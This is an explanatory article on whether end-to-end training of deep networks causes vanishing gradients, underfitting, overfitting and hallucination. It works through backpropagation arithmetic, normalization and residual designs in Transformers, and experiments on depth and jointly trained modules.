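# Does end-to-end training cause vanishing gradients, underfitting, overfitting and hallucination in deep networks?

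## What is end-to-end training, and what would show that it causes a failure?

End-to-end training is the usual method for training deep neural networks. It runs examples through the whole network, measures the error at the output as a single number, and adjusts all the layers together to reduce that number. Duan and Príncipe (2021), in *Training Deep Architectures Without End-to-End Backpropagation*, call it the de facto standard since almost the beginning of deep learning. Critics blame it for gradients that vanish before they reach the early layers, networks that underfit or overfit their data, and language models that state falsehoods as fact. Judging these claims requires knowing what the method consists of, because much else happens in the same systems at the same time.

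### A network, a loss and one step of training

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies them by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function. The first layer receives the input, such as the pixels of an image, and the last produces the output. A deep network has many layers in between.

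The loss is a single number that measures how bad a network's outputs are, and training adjusts the network to reduce it. For a network that predicts a quantity, the loss may be the squared difference between prediction and target. For one that assigns probabilities, it is usually the cross-entropy, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer. A probability of 1 on the right answer gives a loss of 0, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6.

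The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each weight. Each slope measures how the loss changes when that weight changes a little. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step against its slope. The size of the step depends on the learning rate, a small number that the developer picks.

A large network has billions of weights, and computing the slope for each one separately would take far too long. Backpropagation computes them all in one pass from the output back to the input, using the chain rule of calculus. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986), by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams, made the procedure famous. Slides for Stanford's CS231n course emphasize that it is modular, since each operation computes only its own local slope and the algorithm multiplies these slopes together.

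Teaching notes from the University of Cambridge show the chain rule on a network with one neuron per layer. An example with two such layers is enough here. The input and the target are both 2. The first layer multiplies the input by a weight w₁ = 0.5 and replaces any negative result with zero. The second layer multiplies the first layer's output by w₂ = 3.

- Forward: the first layer gives 0.5 × 2 = 1, the second gives 3 × 1 = 3, and the squared error is (3 − 2)² = 1.
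- Backward, at the output: the slope of the loss with respect to the output is 2 × (3 − 2) = 2. The slope for w₂ is that number times what the second layer received, 2 × 1 = 2.
- Backward, one layer down: the slope with respect to the first layer's result is 2 × w₂ = 6. The slope for w₁ is that number times the input, 6 × 2 = 12.
- Step: with a learning rate of 0.01, w₂ goes from 3 to 2.98 and w₁ from 0.5 to 0.38. The network now outputs about 2.26, and the loss has fallen from 1 to about 0.07.

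The slope for w₁ contains w₂ as a factor. In a network of fifty layers, the slope for the first weight contains a factor from every layer above it, and if those factors are small, their product is close to zero. Early in training, w₂ is also still more or less random, so the correction that reaches w₁ has passed through a layer that does not work yet.

### What makes training end-to-end

Glasmachers (2017), in *Limits of End-to-End Learning*, defines end-to-end learning as gradient-based learning applied to a whole system. The designer makes every module differentiable, meaning that its output changes smoothly enough with each weight for a slope to exist, and then trains all the modules at once. This approach is attractive because it trains every module directly for the final goal, so the designer doesn't have to invent a separate training task for each one.

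The alternative is to train the parts separately. In the small example, we could block the gradient between the two layers. The second layer would learn as before, but w₁ would receive no slope from the output and would need its own loss. Training each block of a network on its own loss, with no gradient passing between blocks, is called local learning. Glasmachers regards layer-by-layer training as the exact opposite of end-to-end learning.

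An older alternative is the hand-built pipeline, most clearly seen in speech recognition. In *End-to-End Speech Recognition*, Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues (2023) divide the classical system into four components: a feature extractor that processes the sound, an acoustic model that relates the features to speech sounds, a language model that estimates which word sequences are likely, and a search procedure that combines the evidence into a transcript. A pronunciation dictionary linked speech sounds to words. *No Need for a Lexicon?* (2017) points out that engineers trained the acoustic, pronunciation and language models separately and curated the dictionary by hand. The stages therefore could not adapt to one another's mistakes.

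In *Deep Speech*, Hannun, Case and colleagues (2014) replaced most of this with one network of five hidden layers that converts a spectrogram into letter probabilities. A single loss compares the network's output with the correct transcript, and backpropagation carries the gradient through the whole network. On a noisy test set they built themselves, the system got 19.1% of words wrong, against 30.5% for the best commercial system they tried. The system was not fully end-to-end, though. The network alone made errors such as "bostin" for "boston", so they added a language model, trained separately on 220 million phrases of text, to help choose the final words.

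Such mixtures are common, and "end-to-end" has many senses. Prabhavalkar and colleagues list eight in speech recognition alone, including joint training with a single objective, training from scratch, and doing without outside resources such as dictionaries. *Explorative Modeling* (2026) uses the term in another sense, for a generative model that produces samples the same way during training and in use. The four claims concern joint training, which adjusts all parts of a network together using the gradient of one loss at its output.

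### Training error, test error and the making of a language model

Training error is a network's error on the examples it trained on, and test error is its error on examples held out of training. A network underfits when it fails to fit even the training data well. It overfits when it fits the training data in ways that worsen its predictions on new data. The usual sign of overfitting is a low training error with a much higher test error.

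For a language model, the examples are stretches of text. The network assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the loss is the cross-entropy on the token that actually follows. *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining* (Moon, Zaheer and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model with about 400 million weights end to end, on about 7.5 billion tokens in 14,300 steps of gradient descent. Its loss on text kept out of training was 2.418 per token, equivalent to a geometric mean probability of about 9% on the actual next token. A model in the 125-million-weight class, trained on less text, reached 2.771, or about 6%. Commercial models are much larger, but their loss likewise depends only on which words the text contains, whether or not the text is true.

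This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model, which does little besides continue text. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it further on example answers, people's preferences between answers, or rewards, such as a reward for correctly solving a mathematics problem. The gradient usually runs through the whole network again, so post-training is end-to-end in the same sense as pretraining, but with different data and a different loss.

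### Four charges from different critics

The claim that end-to-end training causes vanishing gradients comes from people who work on other training methods. Duan and Príncipe list it first among the shortcomings of end-to-end backpropagation, and *Information-Theoretic Greedy Layer-wise Training for Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025) makes much the same claim. Glasmachers (2017) argues that end-to-end training can cause underfitting because modules that learn at the same time can hamper one another until nothing learns, though he calls his work a position paper and his test problems somewhat contrived. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017) reports a related result on a simple problem, where end-to-end training was much slower than training on a decomposed version and made no progress once the problem was large enough.

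*Putting An End to End-to-End* (Löwe, O'Connor and Veeling, 2019) is the source for the overfitting claim, but it makes the claim only about supervised training, which needs a human label for every example. It argues that supervised training runs a higher risk of overfitting because a deep network often has more weights than there are labels.

The most direct evidence on hallucination comes from *Neural data-to-text generation* (Castro Ferreira, van der Lee and colleagues, 2019), which compared systems that turn a few database facts into English sentences. Some were single end-to-end networks and others were pipelines of five steps. Two of the researchers checked the texts for 75 inputs without knowing which system had written each one. The two end-to-end systems added content that was not in the input in 41% and 53% of texts, and the matching neural pipelines did so in 1% and 8%. For example,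 one end-to-end system was given four facts about the singer Ace Wilder and produced a sentence about a test pilot from Dallas.

Underfitting and overfitting are close to opposites, so it makes sense to examine each claimed effect of end-to-end training separately. A network trained this way can also fail for at least five different reasons, which critics often conflate.

- Gradients pass through many layers. This does belong to end-to-end training, and the long path disappears if one cuts the network into separately trained blocks.
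- The loss may reward the wrong thing. *H-Neurons* (2025), a study of neurons associated with hallucination, argues that the objectives of pretraining and post-training both favour confident answers over admissions of uncertainty. A network trained block by block could have the same objectives.
- The data may be scarce or wrong. Löwe and colleagues worry about too few labels. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026), in *HALAS*, a study of words that speech recognisers invent, name unreliable training data as one cause.
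- The architecture may be at fault, meaning the number of layers, the functions inside them and the connections between them. Hannun and colleagues capped the output of each unit at 20 to keep values in their network from exploding, and they could do so without giving up end-to-end training.
- The grading may favour bad habits. Lecture notes by Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo (2026), in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, trace the origin of hallucinations to pretraining but their persistence to evaluation. If a test gives a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", a model that guesses will outscore one that abstains.

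### Three questions about cause

The closest thing to an experiment on end-to-end training itself is to remove the end-to-end gradients and see whether the failure disappears, provided little else changes. Moon and colleagues come close to meeting this condition. They cut the same language model into one, two or four blocks with no gradient between them. The one-block version is exactly ordinary end-to-end training, but in the others each block below the last needs a small extra network and its own loss. Webb, Reynolds and colleagues (2019), in *To Ensemble or Not Ensemble*, worked with a group of networks whose predictions are combined, and blended the gradient gradually from separate training to full end-to-end training. This shows where between the two a failure sets in.

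It is hard to compare end-to-end training with stage-by-stage training without changing anything else. *End-to-end optimisation of HEP triggers* (2026) compares them on the filters that decide which particle collisions a physics experiment keeps. Both methods used the same data split, starting weights and settings, but the stages had their own losses, so the loss changed along with the route of the gradient. The comparison by Castro Ferreira and colleagues is less controlled. Their pipelines learned from extra labels that gave the correct order of the facts, the division into sentences and the wording, which the end-to-end systems did not receive. The neural steps in the pipelines were also deep networks trained by backpropagation. The gap in hallucination is large and probably real, but it may be due more to the extra labels than to the lack of gradients between steps.

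If a failure also occurs in systems that were not trained end to end, then end-to-end training is not necessary for it. Studies that look only at end-to-end systems cannot test this. Barański and colleagues found hallucinations from all seven speech recognisers they tested, but all seven were end-to-end models. *Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition* (2024) describes hallucination as a problem specific to deep learning and absent from "parametric" models. That would be evidence against deep networks in general, but it would not show that the training method is responsible, because developers train nearly all deep networks end to end. The study by Castro Ferreira and colleagues contains a more useful comparison, since the reference texts, which people wrote, also went beyond the input in 12% of cases. The rate of failure matters too, because end-to-end training could make a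 failure more common without being necessary for it, just as smoking causes lung cancer even though people who never smoked also get it.

If developers can remove a failure with better data, another loss, a changed architecture or fairer grading while the gradient still runs from output to input, then end-to-end training is not sufficient to produce that failure, and there is little practical reason to abandon the method. But such a repair does not prove that end-to-end training played no part in the failure. Duan and Príncipe credit residual connections with helping to make networks of thousands of layers trainable. These connections change the architecture, but they also change the gradient's path by letting it bypass layers.

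## Why do gradients vanish in deep networks, and how far has this been fixed?

The gradient for an early weight contains a factor from every later layer, and a long product of similar numbers rarely stays near 1. If most factors are below 1, the gradient can become so small that the early layers learn little, which is called the vanishing gradient problem. If most are above 1, the gradient can grow so large that a single training step ruins the network's weights, which is called the exploding gradient problem.

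### The product of slopes

Suppose layer k turns a list of numbers xₖ into the next list, xₖ₊₁ = f(Wₖxₖ), where Wₖ holds the layer's weights and f is its nonlinear function. The layer's Jacobian, Jₖ, is the table of all its slopes. It records how much each number in xₖ₊₁ changes when each number in xₖ changes a little, and it equals Wₖ with every row multiplied by the slope of f at that unit. For a network that ends in xₙ, the chain rule gives:

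gradient at x₁ = gradient at xₙ × Jₙ₋₁ × Jₙ₋₂ × … × J₁

If no layer's Jacobian can stretch a vector by more than a factor of a, the gradient at x₁ is at most aⁿ⁻¹ times as large as the gradient at the output. When a is below 1, this bound shrinks exponentially with depth. When a is above 1, the gradient won't necessarily explode, because it must also point in directions that successive layers stretch. The table shows how the gradient changes when every layer scales it by the same factor.

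| Factor per layer | After 20 layers | After 100 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.0000000000009 | 6 × 10⁻⁶¹ |
| 0.71 | 0.001 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.00003 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 6.7 | 13,800 |

The first row is the classic case. Early networks often used the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Its slope is σ(z) × (1 − σ(z)), which peaks at 0.25 when z = 0. With one neuron per layer and weights of size 1, each layer multiplies the gradient by at most 0.25, so after 20 layers less than a trillionth of it remains.

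Larger weights don't reliably help. A weight of 4 would cancel a slope of 0.25, but an input of 0.5 through that weight gives z = 2, where the slope is only about 0.105. The gradient is then multiplied by about 0.42, unless a bias brings z back towards 0.

A recurrent network has the same problem across time steps. It reads a sequence one step at a time, updating an internal state, for example hₜ = σ(w·hₜ₋₁ + u·xₜ), where xₜ is the input at step t. Training unrolls these steps into a chain, so a text of 100 words acts like a network of 100 layers. The slope of the last state with respect to the first is a product of 99 factors, each equal to w times a slope of the sigmoid. Because every factor contains the same w, the effect of a value that is slightly too small or too large compounds at every step.

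The total gradient for w doesn't vanish, though, because it is a sum over all time steps and the terms for recent steps stay large. The network still learns, but mainly from short-range patterns. For example, it may learn which word tends to follow another, but not that a verb must agree with a subject thirty words earlier.

### From diagnosis to first repairs

Sepp Hochreiter formally identified the problem in his diploma thesis in Munich in 1991. In 1994, Yoshua Bengio, Patrice Simard and Paolo Frasconi showed that a recurrent network must damp small disturbances to its state to hold information reliably, but this damping also multiplies the gradient by a factor below 1 at each step, so the gradient from distant steps vanishes.

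For a while, some researchers avoided long gradient paths. In 2006, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues trained deep networks one layer at a time without labels, and researchers then used backpropagation only to fine-tune the result. In 2010, Xavier Glorot and Bengio studied why ordinary training from random weights did so much worse. They found that sigmoid units in the top hidden layer quickly drifted to the flat ends of the sigmoid curve, where the slope is close to zero. They also proposed a better scale for the starting weights.

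That scale is meant to keep the variance of the gradient roughly constant from layer to layer. Suppose each layer has 1,000 units and independent random weights with mean zero. Going backwards, each unit's gradient is a sum of 1,000 terms, so the variance of the gradient changes at each layer by a factor of 1,000 times the variance of the weights (leaving aside the slope of f). Weights with a standard deviation of 0.01 give a factor of 0.1, and after 20 layers the typical gradient has shrunk to a ten-billionth of its original size. A standard deviation of about 0.032 makes the factor 1. Keeping the variance constant in the forward pass requires a similar condition based on the number of inputs, so Glorot and Bengio compromised by setting the variance of the weights to 2 divided by the sum of a layer's inputs and outputs. However, good initialization only fixes the problem at the start of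 training, because the weights then change.

Rectified linear units, which replace negative numbers with zero as in the two-layer example, remove the factor of 0.25. Their slope is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, so an active unit passes the gradient on in full and an inactive one blocks it. The gradient is still multiplied by the weights. Since about half the units are inactive at the start of training, the starting variance of the weights has to double to compensate.

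Clipping is a cruder remedy for exploding gradients. If the whole gradient is longer than some limit, the training program scales it down to that limit, which keeps a single step from doing great damage. Scaling up the whole gradient doesn't cure vanishing, because the early layers' gradients stay just as small relative to the late layers'. Optimizers such as Adam rescale the step for each weight separately, which compensates for moderate differences. But they also add a small constant, commonly 10⁻⁸, to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. A gradient of 10⁻¹² is so much smaller than this constant that the step stays tiny.

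### Gates, normalization and shortcuts

In 1997, Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the long short-term memory (LSTM), which gives a recurrent network a memory cell that it updates by addition: cₜ = fₜ·cₜ₋₁ + iₜ·gₜ. Here gₜ is new content, and fₜ and iₜ are gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes. Along the cell's direct path, the gradient is multiplied by fₜ at each step. The original version had no fₜ, so this factor was exactly 1. Later researchers added the gate so that the cell could discard old content. If the gate stays at 0.99, 37% of the gradient remains after 100 steps.

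Highway networks applied this idea across layers instead of time steps. Each layer outputs a gated mixture of its input and a transformation of that input, so the gradient can bypass the transformation.

Normalization rescales the numbers inside a network to a standard size. Batch normalization does this for each unit across a batch of examples, and layer normalization does it across the units of a layer for a single example. With either method, the scale of a layer's weights no longer affects the product of Jacobians. If all the weights become ten times larger, the layer's output does too, but the normalization divides by ten times as much, so the combined Jacobian stays the same. Normalization also keeps the inputs of a sigmoid away from its flat ends.

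Residual connections, which Kaiming He and colleagues introduced in 2015, replace the gates with plain addition: xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + F(xₖ). Each layer's Jacobian becomes I + ∂F/∂x, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. For three layers with one neuron each and slopes a, b and c, the gradient is multiplied by abc in an ordinary network and by (1 + a)(1 + b)(1 + c) in a residual one, which expands to 1 + a + b + c + ab + ac + bc + abc. If all three slopes are 0.1, the ordinary product is 0.001 and the residual one is about 1.33. The leading 1 represents the gradient that passes straight from the output to the input through the additions, and it stays 1 however many layers there are.

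The shortcut does not by itself prevent gradients from exploding, since 1.1 multiplied by itself enough times also becomes huge. Kaiming He and colleagues introduced it mainly because a 56-layer network had a higher training error than a 20-layer one, rather than to fix vanishing gradients. Normalization had already kept the deeper network's gradients healthy.

### Where a Transformer normalizes

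The Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all large language models, combines residual connections with layer normalization (LN). Each block has an attention sublayer, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward sublayer, which processes each token separately. Each sublayer has its own residual connection. In the original 2017 design, called post-norm, normalization comes after the addition, so the next x is LN(x + F(x)).

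*Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (Chen and Wei, 2026) shows with a short calculation that post-norm brings the vanishing gradient back. At the start of training, x and F(x) have about the same length and point in unrelated directions, so their sum is about √2 times as long as either. The normalization divides by that length, which shrinks the gradient on the shortcut by the same factor. After L sublayers, 2^(−L/2) of the gradient is left, or about one part in 17 million for a model of 24 blocks (48 sublayers). This estimate ignores the gradient that flows through F, so it gives the trend rather than an exact size.

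Experiments show the same trend. In *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) trained models that differed only in their normalization and measured perplexity, which is 1 divided by the geometric mean probability of the actual next token. With 130 million weights, post-norm reached 26.95, close to the 26.73 of the main alternative. With 250 million, post-norm training failed, ending at 1,410 against 21.92 for the alternative. The shrinking shortcut may not be the only cause. *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse* (2026) also attributes such failures to rank collapse, in which the representations of different tokens become nearly alike.

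The main alternative is pre-norm, which most large language models now use. It normalizes only the input of F, so the next x is x + F(LN(x)). The shortcut carries x unchanged, so the Jacobian is again the identity plus a second term.

### The curse of depth

Pre-norm has its own drawback. Each sublayer adds its output to the residual stream, the running total on the shortcut, so the stream grows. If each sublayer adds an unrelated vector of length 1, the stream has length 10 after 100 sublayers, and the next sublayer adds a vector only a tenth as long as the stream. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes this as a falling share for each layer, which the developers of the Kimi models call dilution. Because LN divides by the length of the stream, the second term of the Jacobian also shrinks, and a late layer passes its input on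 almost unchanged.

Sun and colleagues call the result the curse of depth. They removed one layer at a time from trained models, without retraining, and tested each resulting model on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge. In the pre-norm models, many layers beyond the 18th could be removed with little effect, while removing early layers did serious harm. In BERT-Large, an older post-norm model, the early layers were dispensable instead. Two small models that differed only in where the normalization was placed showed the same contrast.

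The curse of depth is a separate problem from vanishing gradients. Vanishing gradients leave the layers furthest from the output with too little gradient to learn from, as seems to have happened in BERT-Large, while the curse of depth affects the layers nearest the output, which the gradient reaches first.

The theory is less precise than the experiments. According to the paper's abstract, the variance of the residual stream grows exponentially with depth, but the proof only shows that the growth is between linear and exponential. If it is exponential, the gradient across the whole network stays below a fixed limit. This limit rules out exploding gradients but not vanishing ones, which the identity term protects against.

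The proposed fix, LayerNorm Scaling, divides the normalized input of layer l by √l. In a 130-million-weight model, this kept the variance in the last layer to about 25, compared with 175 for plain pre-norm. Perplexity fell from 17.02 to 15.71 in a 1-billion-weight model, and loss fell from 2.69 to 2.50 in a 7-billion-weight model.

Later work mostly confirms that extra layers help little, but the explanations differ. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) varied only the number of layers, from 12 to 32, and found that deeper models used their layers less effectively, though its analysis gives no reason to expect depth alone to make gradients unstable. According to *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026), loss in language models falls in inverse proportion to depth, probably because many similar layers average out one another's errors. If so,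 the late layers do contribute, but more by reducing error than by carrying out successive steps of a computation.

*The Depth Delusion* (2026) argues that gradients still vanish in Transformers. It models the gradient as decaying exponentially as it passes back through the layers, with a decay length that grows only logarithmically with the network's width, and concludes that the earliest layers of a deep model cannot learn effectively. This is hard to reconcile with the pruning results. If the early layers of pre-norm models had hardly learned, removing them should do little harm, but it does more harm than removing any other layers.

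### New shortcuts in large models

Several recent designs change the residual connection itself. Hyper-connections replace the single stream with several parallel ones, usually four, and let the network learn a matrix that mixes them at every layer. This improves performance, but the shortcut again multiplies the gradient by one learned matrix after another, whereas a plain residual connection multiplies it by 1.

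In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek measured the consequences in a model with 27 billion weights. The product of the mixing matrices amplified signals by up to about 3,000 times, and the loss and the size of the gradient both jumped at around step 12,000. Their remedy, manifold-constrained hyper-connections, allows only matrices with no negative entries in which each row and column sums to 1. Such a matrix redistributes the signal among the streams without changing its average, and so does a product of such matrices. For example, a two-stream matrix with 0.7 on the diagonal and 0.3 elsewhere, used at every layer, shrinks the difference between the streams to 0.4 of its size each time but leaves their average unchanged.

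The program only approximates the constraint, by rescaling rows and columns 20 times. The largest amplification was about 1.6. The final loss was 0.021 lower than with ordinary residual connections, and training took 6.7% longer.

DeepSeek then used the method in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), whose larger model has 61 layers and 1.6 trillion weights and trained on 33 trillion tokens. Training was still sometimes unstable, and the loss would suddenly jump. The developers traced these jumps to extreme values in the mixture-of-experts layers, which send each token to a few of many small subnetworks. They fixed this by capping those values and by choosing the subnetworks with a slightly older copy of the weights, though they say they don't fully understand why this works. Instability at this scale evidently has causes other than the length of the gradient's path.

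The Kimi team introduced attention residuals to address dilution. Each layer takes a weighted average of the outputs of all earlier layers, with separate weights for each token. This stops the residual stream from growing with every addition and gives the gradient direct paths between distant layers. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) uses a version that groups the layers into blocks of eight and uses fewer computing resources.

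The most careful comparison of these designs is *DepthBench*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026). They trained ten architectures with about 400 million weights each, some shallow and wide and others deep and narrow, and tuned the learning rate for each.

| Design | Loss with 16 layers | Loss with 32 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | 2.759 | 2.782 |
| Attention residuals (full version) | 2.751 | 2.718 |
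| Hyper-connections (unconstrained) | 2.729 | 2.699 |

The two newer designs kept improving up to 70 layers. The less resource-intensive and more stable variants gained less from depth. Attention residuals with blocks did best at 20 layers, and the constrained hyper-connections did best at 24. The differences are small. Pre-norm gained nothing from trading width for depth in this range, but because the deeper models were also narrower, this doesn't show that adding layers to a given model makes it worse. Exploding gradients also occurred once, in a 500-million-weight model with unconstrained hyper-connections. That model was the shallowest and widest of its group, so depth was not the obvious cause.

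### Networks with hundreds of layers

In *LayerRoPE*, Srivastava and Kanan (2026) increased the depth of narrow language models from 48 to 512 layers while keeping the width fixed. The models had up to 111 million weights. Post-norm training broke down at 192 layers and above. Models with LayerNorm Scaling, the proposed cure for the curse of depth, got worse beyond 96 layers. Pre-norm models improved up to 256 layers but were worse at 512.

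Srivastava and Kanan's own method kept improving with depth almost up to 512 layers and had the lowest loss at every depth. It replaces the separate normalization weights of each layer with one shared set, which it scales and rotates according to the layer's position. In the trained models, this made the residual stream larger than usual, while the late layers read less from it and wrote more to it. Srivastava and Kanan conclude that the growth of the stream is not a defect in itself, contrary to the reasoning behind LayerNorm Scaling. Their results give good reason to doubt that the cause of the curse of depth is settled. They also show that ordinary pre-norm gradients can train a 256-layer network well enough for the extra layers to help.

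Chen and Wei went further by repairing post-norm. They multiply the shortcut by the number of sublayers L before adding F, so that F hardly changes the length of the sum and the normalization hardly shrinks the gradient. With 48 sublayers, about 99% of the gradient on the shortcut survives, compared with one part in 17 million in ordinary post-norm. The model trained stably with more than 1,000 sublayers, or about 500 Transformer blocks, and did better than pre-norm at every depth tested from 64 to 1,024.

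Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, long used networks of only two to five layers. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, trained networks of up to 1,024 layers to control simulated robots so that they reached goals, using residual connections and layer normalization. Increasing the depth from 4 layers to as many as 64 improved results two- to fivefold on tasks with robot arms and more than fiftyfold on some tasks with a humanoid body. In one maze, performance kept rising up to 1,024 layers.

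The team used the full 1,024 layers only for the critic, the network that judges actions. At that depth, the loss of the actor, the network that picks actions, exploded at the start of training, so the team kept the actor at 512 layers. Depth also helped only with some training methods, so a deep network needs a loss that gives it something useful to learn as well as a clear path for the gradient. The main method that benefited was contrastive learning, which teaches the critic to tell whether a goal comes from the same run as an action. With temporal-difference methods, which train a network to match its own later estimates, results stopped improving at 4 layers.

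### How much of the charge holds

Duan and Príncipe are right that the mechanism is part of end-to-end training. The long product exists only because one loss at the output is used to correct weights many layers away. The layer-by-layer training of 2006 suggests that shortening the product once helped in practice.

But the product of Jacobians describes the network as well as the algorithm. It determines how much a small change in an early layer alters the output, and in the 20-layer sigmoid network such a change has almost no effect. Nudging each early weight by hand and measuring the final loss again would give the same tiny slopes without backpropagation. A block trained on its own loss avoids this only because that loss is close to its layers, and a block with 20 sigmoid layers would have the same problem.

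The successful remedies changed the network but kept end-to-end training. Networks with rectified units, better starting weights, normalization and residual connections are still trained with a single loss at the output, and the gradient still runs through every layer. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) states that residual architectures "largely solve" vanishing and exploding gradients. "Largely" seems right, because the problem returns when designers put something other than the identity on the shortcut, as in post-norm and unconstrained hyper-connections, and gradients can still explode at extreme depth.

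Vanishing gradients are a mostly outdated objection to how developers train large models today. A near-zero gradient in such a model may have nothing to do with depth. In reward-based training, for example, the gradient can disappear because every answer the model tries earns the same reward.

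## When does training a whole network at once leave it underfitted?

A network underfits when it fails to fit even its training data. This commonly happens because no weights would let the network represent the right answer, because the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights) fails to find good weights that exist, or because the developer stops training too early.

A stack of layers without nonlinear functions computes only linear functions, however many layers it has, as Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues note in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026). No training method can make it represent an answer that requires a nonlinear function. Suppose it has to output 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1, and 0 otherwise. A linear function a + bx + cy that gives 0 for (0, 0) and 1 for both (1, 0) and (0, 1) must have a = 0 and b = c = 1, so it gives 2 for (1,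 1) instead of 0.

Stopping too early is easier to fix. In one experiment, Glasmachers ended training once the error on held-out examples had not improved for 20 epochs, or passes through the data. When he waited only 10 epochs, training often failed.

Critics of end-to-end training mainly argue that the optimizer fails. To prove this, they have to show that better weights exist and that the optimizer would not have found them with longer training.

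### A deeper network that fits worse

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reports that "plain" networks, which have no residual connections, can underfit when they are deep. Trained on 50,000 small images in ten classes, a 56-layer plain network ended with a higher training error than a 20-layer one, and the error of a 110-layer network stayed above 60%. On ImageNet, a set of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, a 34-layer plain network also had a higher training error than an 18-layer one.

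Overfitting can't explain this, because an overfitted network has a low training error. The deeper network doesn't lack capacity either. Copying the 20 trained layers into the 56-layer network and setting the other 36 to pass their input on unchanged would give both networks the same error. The optimizer didn't find this solution or an equally good one.

The gradients were a healthy size, and training three times as long on ImageNet didn't help. Kaiming He and colleagues suspected that deep plain networks converge exponentially slowly. If so, tripling the training time would achieve little, and there is no clear distinction between an optimizer that fails and one that would take impractically long to succeed.

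Residual connections reversed the result without adding any weights. When the networks grew from 18 to 34 layers, the error on held-out ImageNet photographs rose from 27.94% to 28.54% for the plain networks but fell from 27.88% to 25.03% for the residual ones. A residual network with 1,202 layers reached a training error below 0.1% on the small images. Kaiming He and colleagues trained all these networks end to end, so the failure depended on the architecture as well as on the training method.

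One explanation for the plain networks' underfitting is that their gradients "shatter", so that similar inputs have almost unrelated gradients. *Conflicting Bundles* cites a proof by David Balduzzi and colleagues that the correlation between gradients shrinks as 1/2ᴸ in a plain network of L layers, but only as 1/√L with residual connections. At 50 layers, that is less than one quadrillionth for the plain network and about 0.14 for the residual one. The training step that helps with one photograph is then almost unrelated to the step that would help with a similar one, even if the gradients are large.

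Mehmeti-Göpel and Wand (2025), in *ResNets Are Deeper Than You Think*, doubt that this is the full explanation. Raising the learning rate gradually at the start of training can cure shattered gradients in plain networks, but residual networks still perform better. One of the best attempts to close the gap still left more than one percentage point on ImageNet at 101 layers. Mehmeti-Göpel and Wand removed some of the nonlinear units from trained networks, leaving either a mixture of long and short paths or paths of one fixed length. The networks with mixed paths did better, even though both kinds should have been about equally easy to train at that point. Residual networks may therefore also suit natural data better. But this finding concerns accuracy on new data, so it does not explain why the deeper plain networks had a higher training error.

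### Glasmachers's stacked modules

Glasmachers built small networks to test whether modules that learn at the same time hamper one another. Each module receives one of ten symbols, passes it through a bottleneck of four sigmoid units and has to output the same symbol. A single module has only 94 weights and learns the task easily. Glasmachers then stacked several modules, so that the last had to output the symbol given to the first, and trained the whole chain with one loss at the end.

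Each added module, up to four, increased the training effort about tenfold. With five modules, 8 of 10 runs had not solved the task after a billion gradient computations, although the network had only 470 weights and there were only ten examples to learn. Sharing one set of weights among all the modules slowed training further.

He also put the modules on top of an ordinary network for recognizing handwritten digits, which reached about 99.3% accuracy on its own.

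| Modules on top | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 99.3% accuracy |
| 1 | nearly 99%, after much longer training |
| 2 | 3 of 10 runs learned to recognize all ten digits |
| 3 | 1 of 10 runs did |
| 4 | no learning, and the weights stayed close to their starting values |

In a control experiment, Glasmachers started the digit network with well-tuned weights. Four modules on top of it still prevented learning, so the problem was the modules, not the digit network. However, training did not damage the well-tuned weights.

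His explanation is that the gradient for each weight depends on all the other weights, so modules don't receive useful corrections while none of them work. He reports that each module can learn once the others are trained and frozen.

A rough calculation suggests that much of this is a severe vanishing gradient problem. Each module multiplies the gradient by the slope of a sigmoid, which is at most 0.25, and by the slope of the softmax, the function that turns the module's ten outputs into probabilities. The softmax slope is about 0.09 when the probabilities are nearly equal, as they usually are before training. Leaving aside the weights, these slopes multiply the gradient by at most about 0.02 per module, and by less than a millionth over four modules. For the same reason, an untrained stack of four modules gives almost the same output for a 3 as for an 8, so the top module has almost nothing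 to learn from.

### A robot that turns in place

Glasmachers's other experiment uses a simplified version of the board game *RoboRally*, in which a robot must plan five moves in advance. It can move forward, turn left, turn right or wait. The robot gains 10 points for reaching the goal, loses 10 for falling into a pit, and loses 1 for waiting or standing in a laser beam. Of the 1,024 possible plans, 25 reach the goal.

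The system has two trainable modules. A world model predicts where each move leads and the reward it brings, and an action selector chooses the moves. In each of 10,000 rounds, the selector takes a gradient step to increase the reward that the world model predicts. The robot then carries out a plan, and the world model learns from the result.

Training the world model and the selector together worked in only 47 of 100 runs. In the other 53, the robot learned to turn in place, which never loses points. Both modules could represent the perfect solution, and each learned flawlessly when trained separately. Training the world model on random moves first and the selector afterwards solved the problem.

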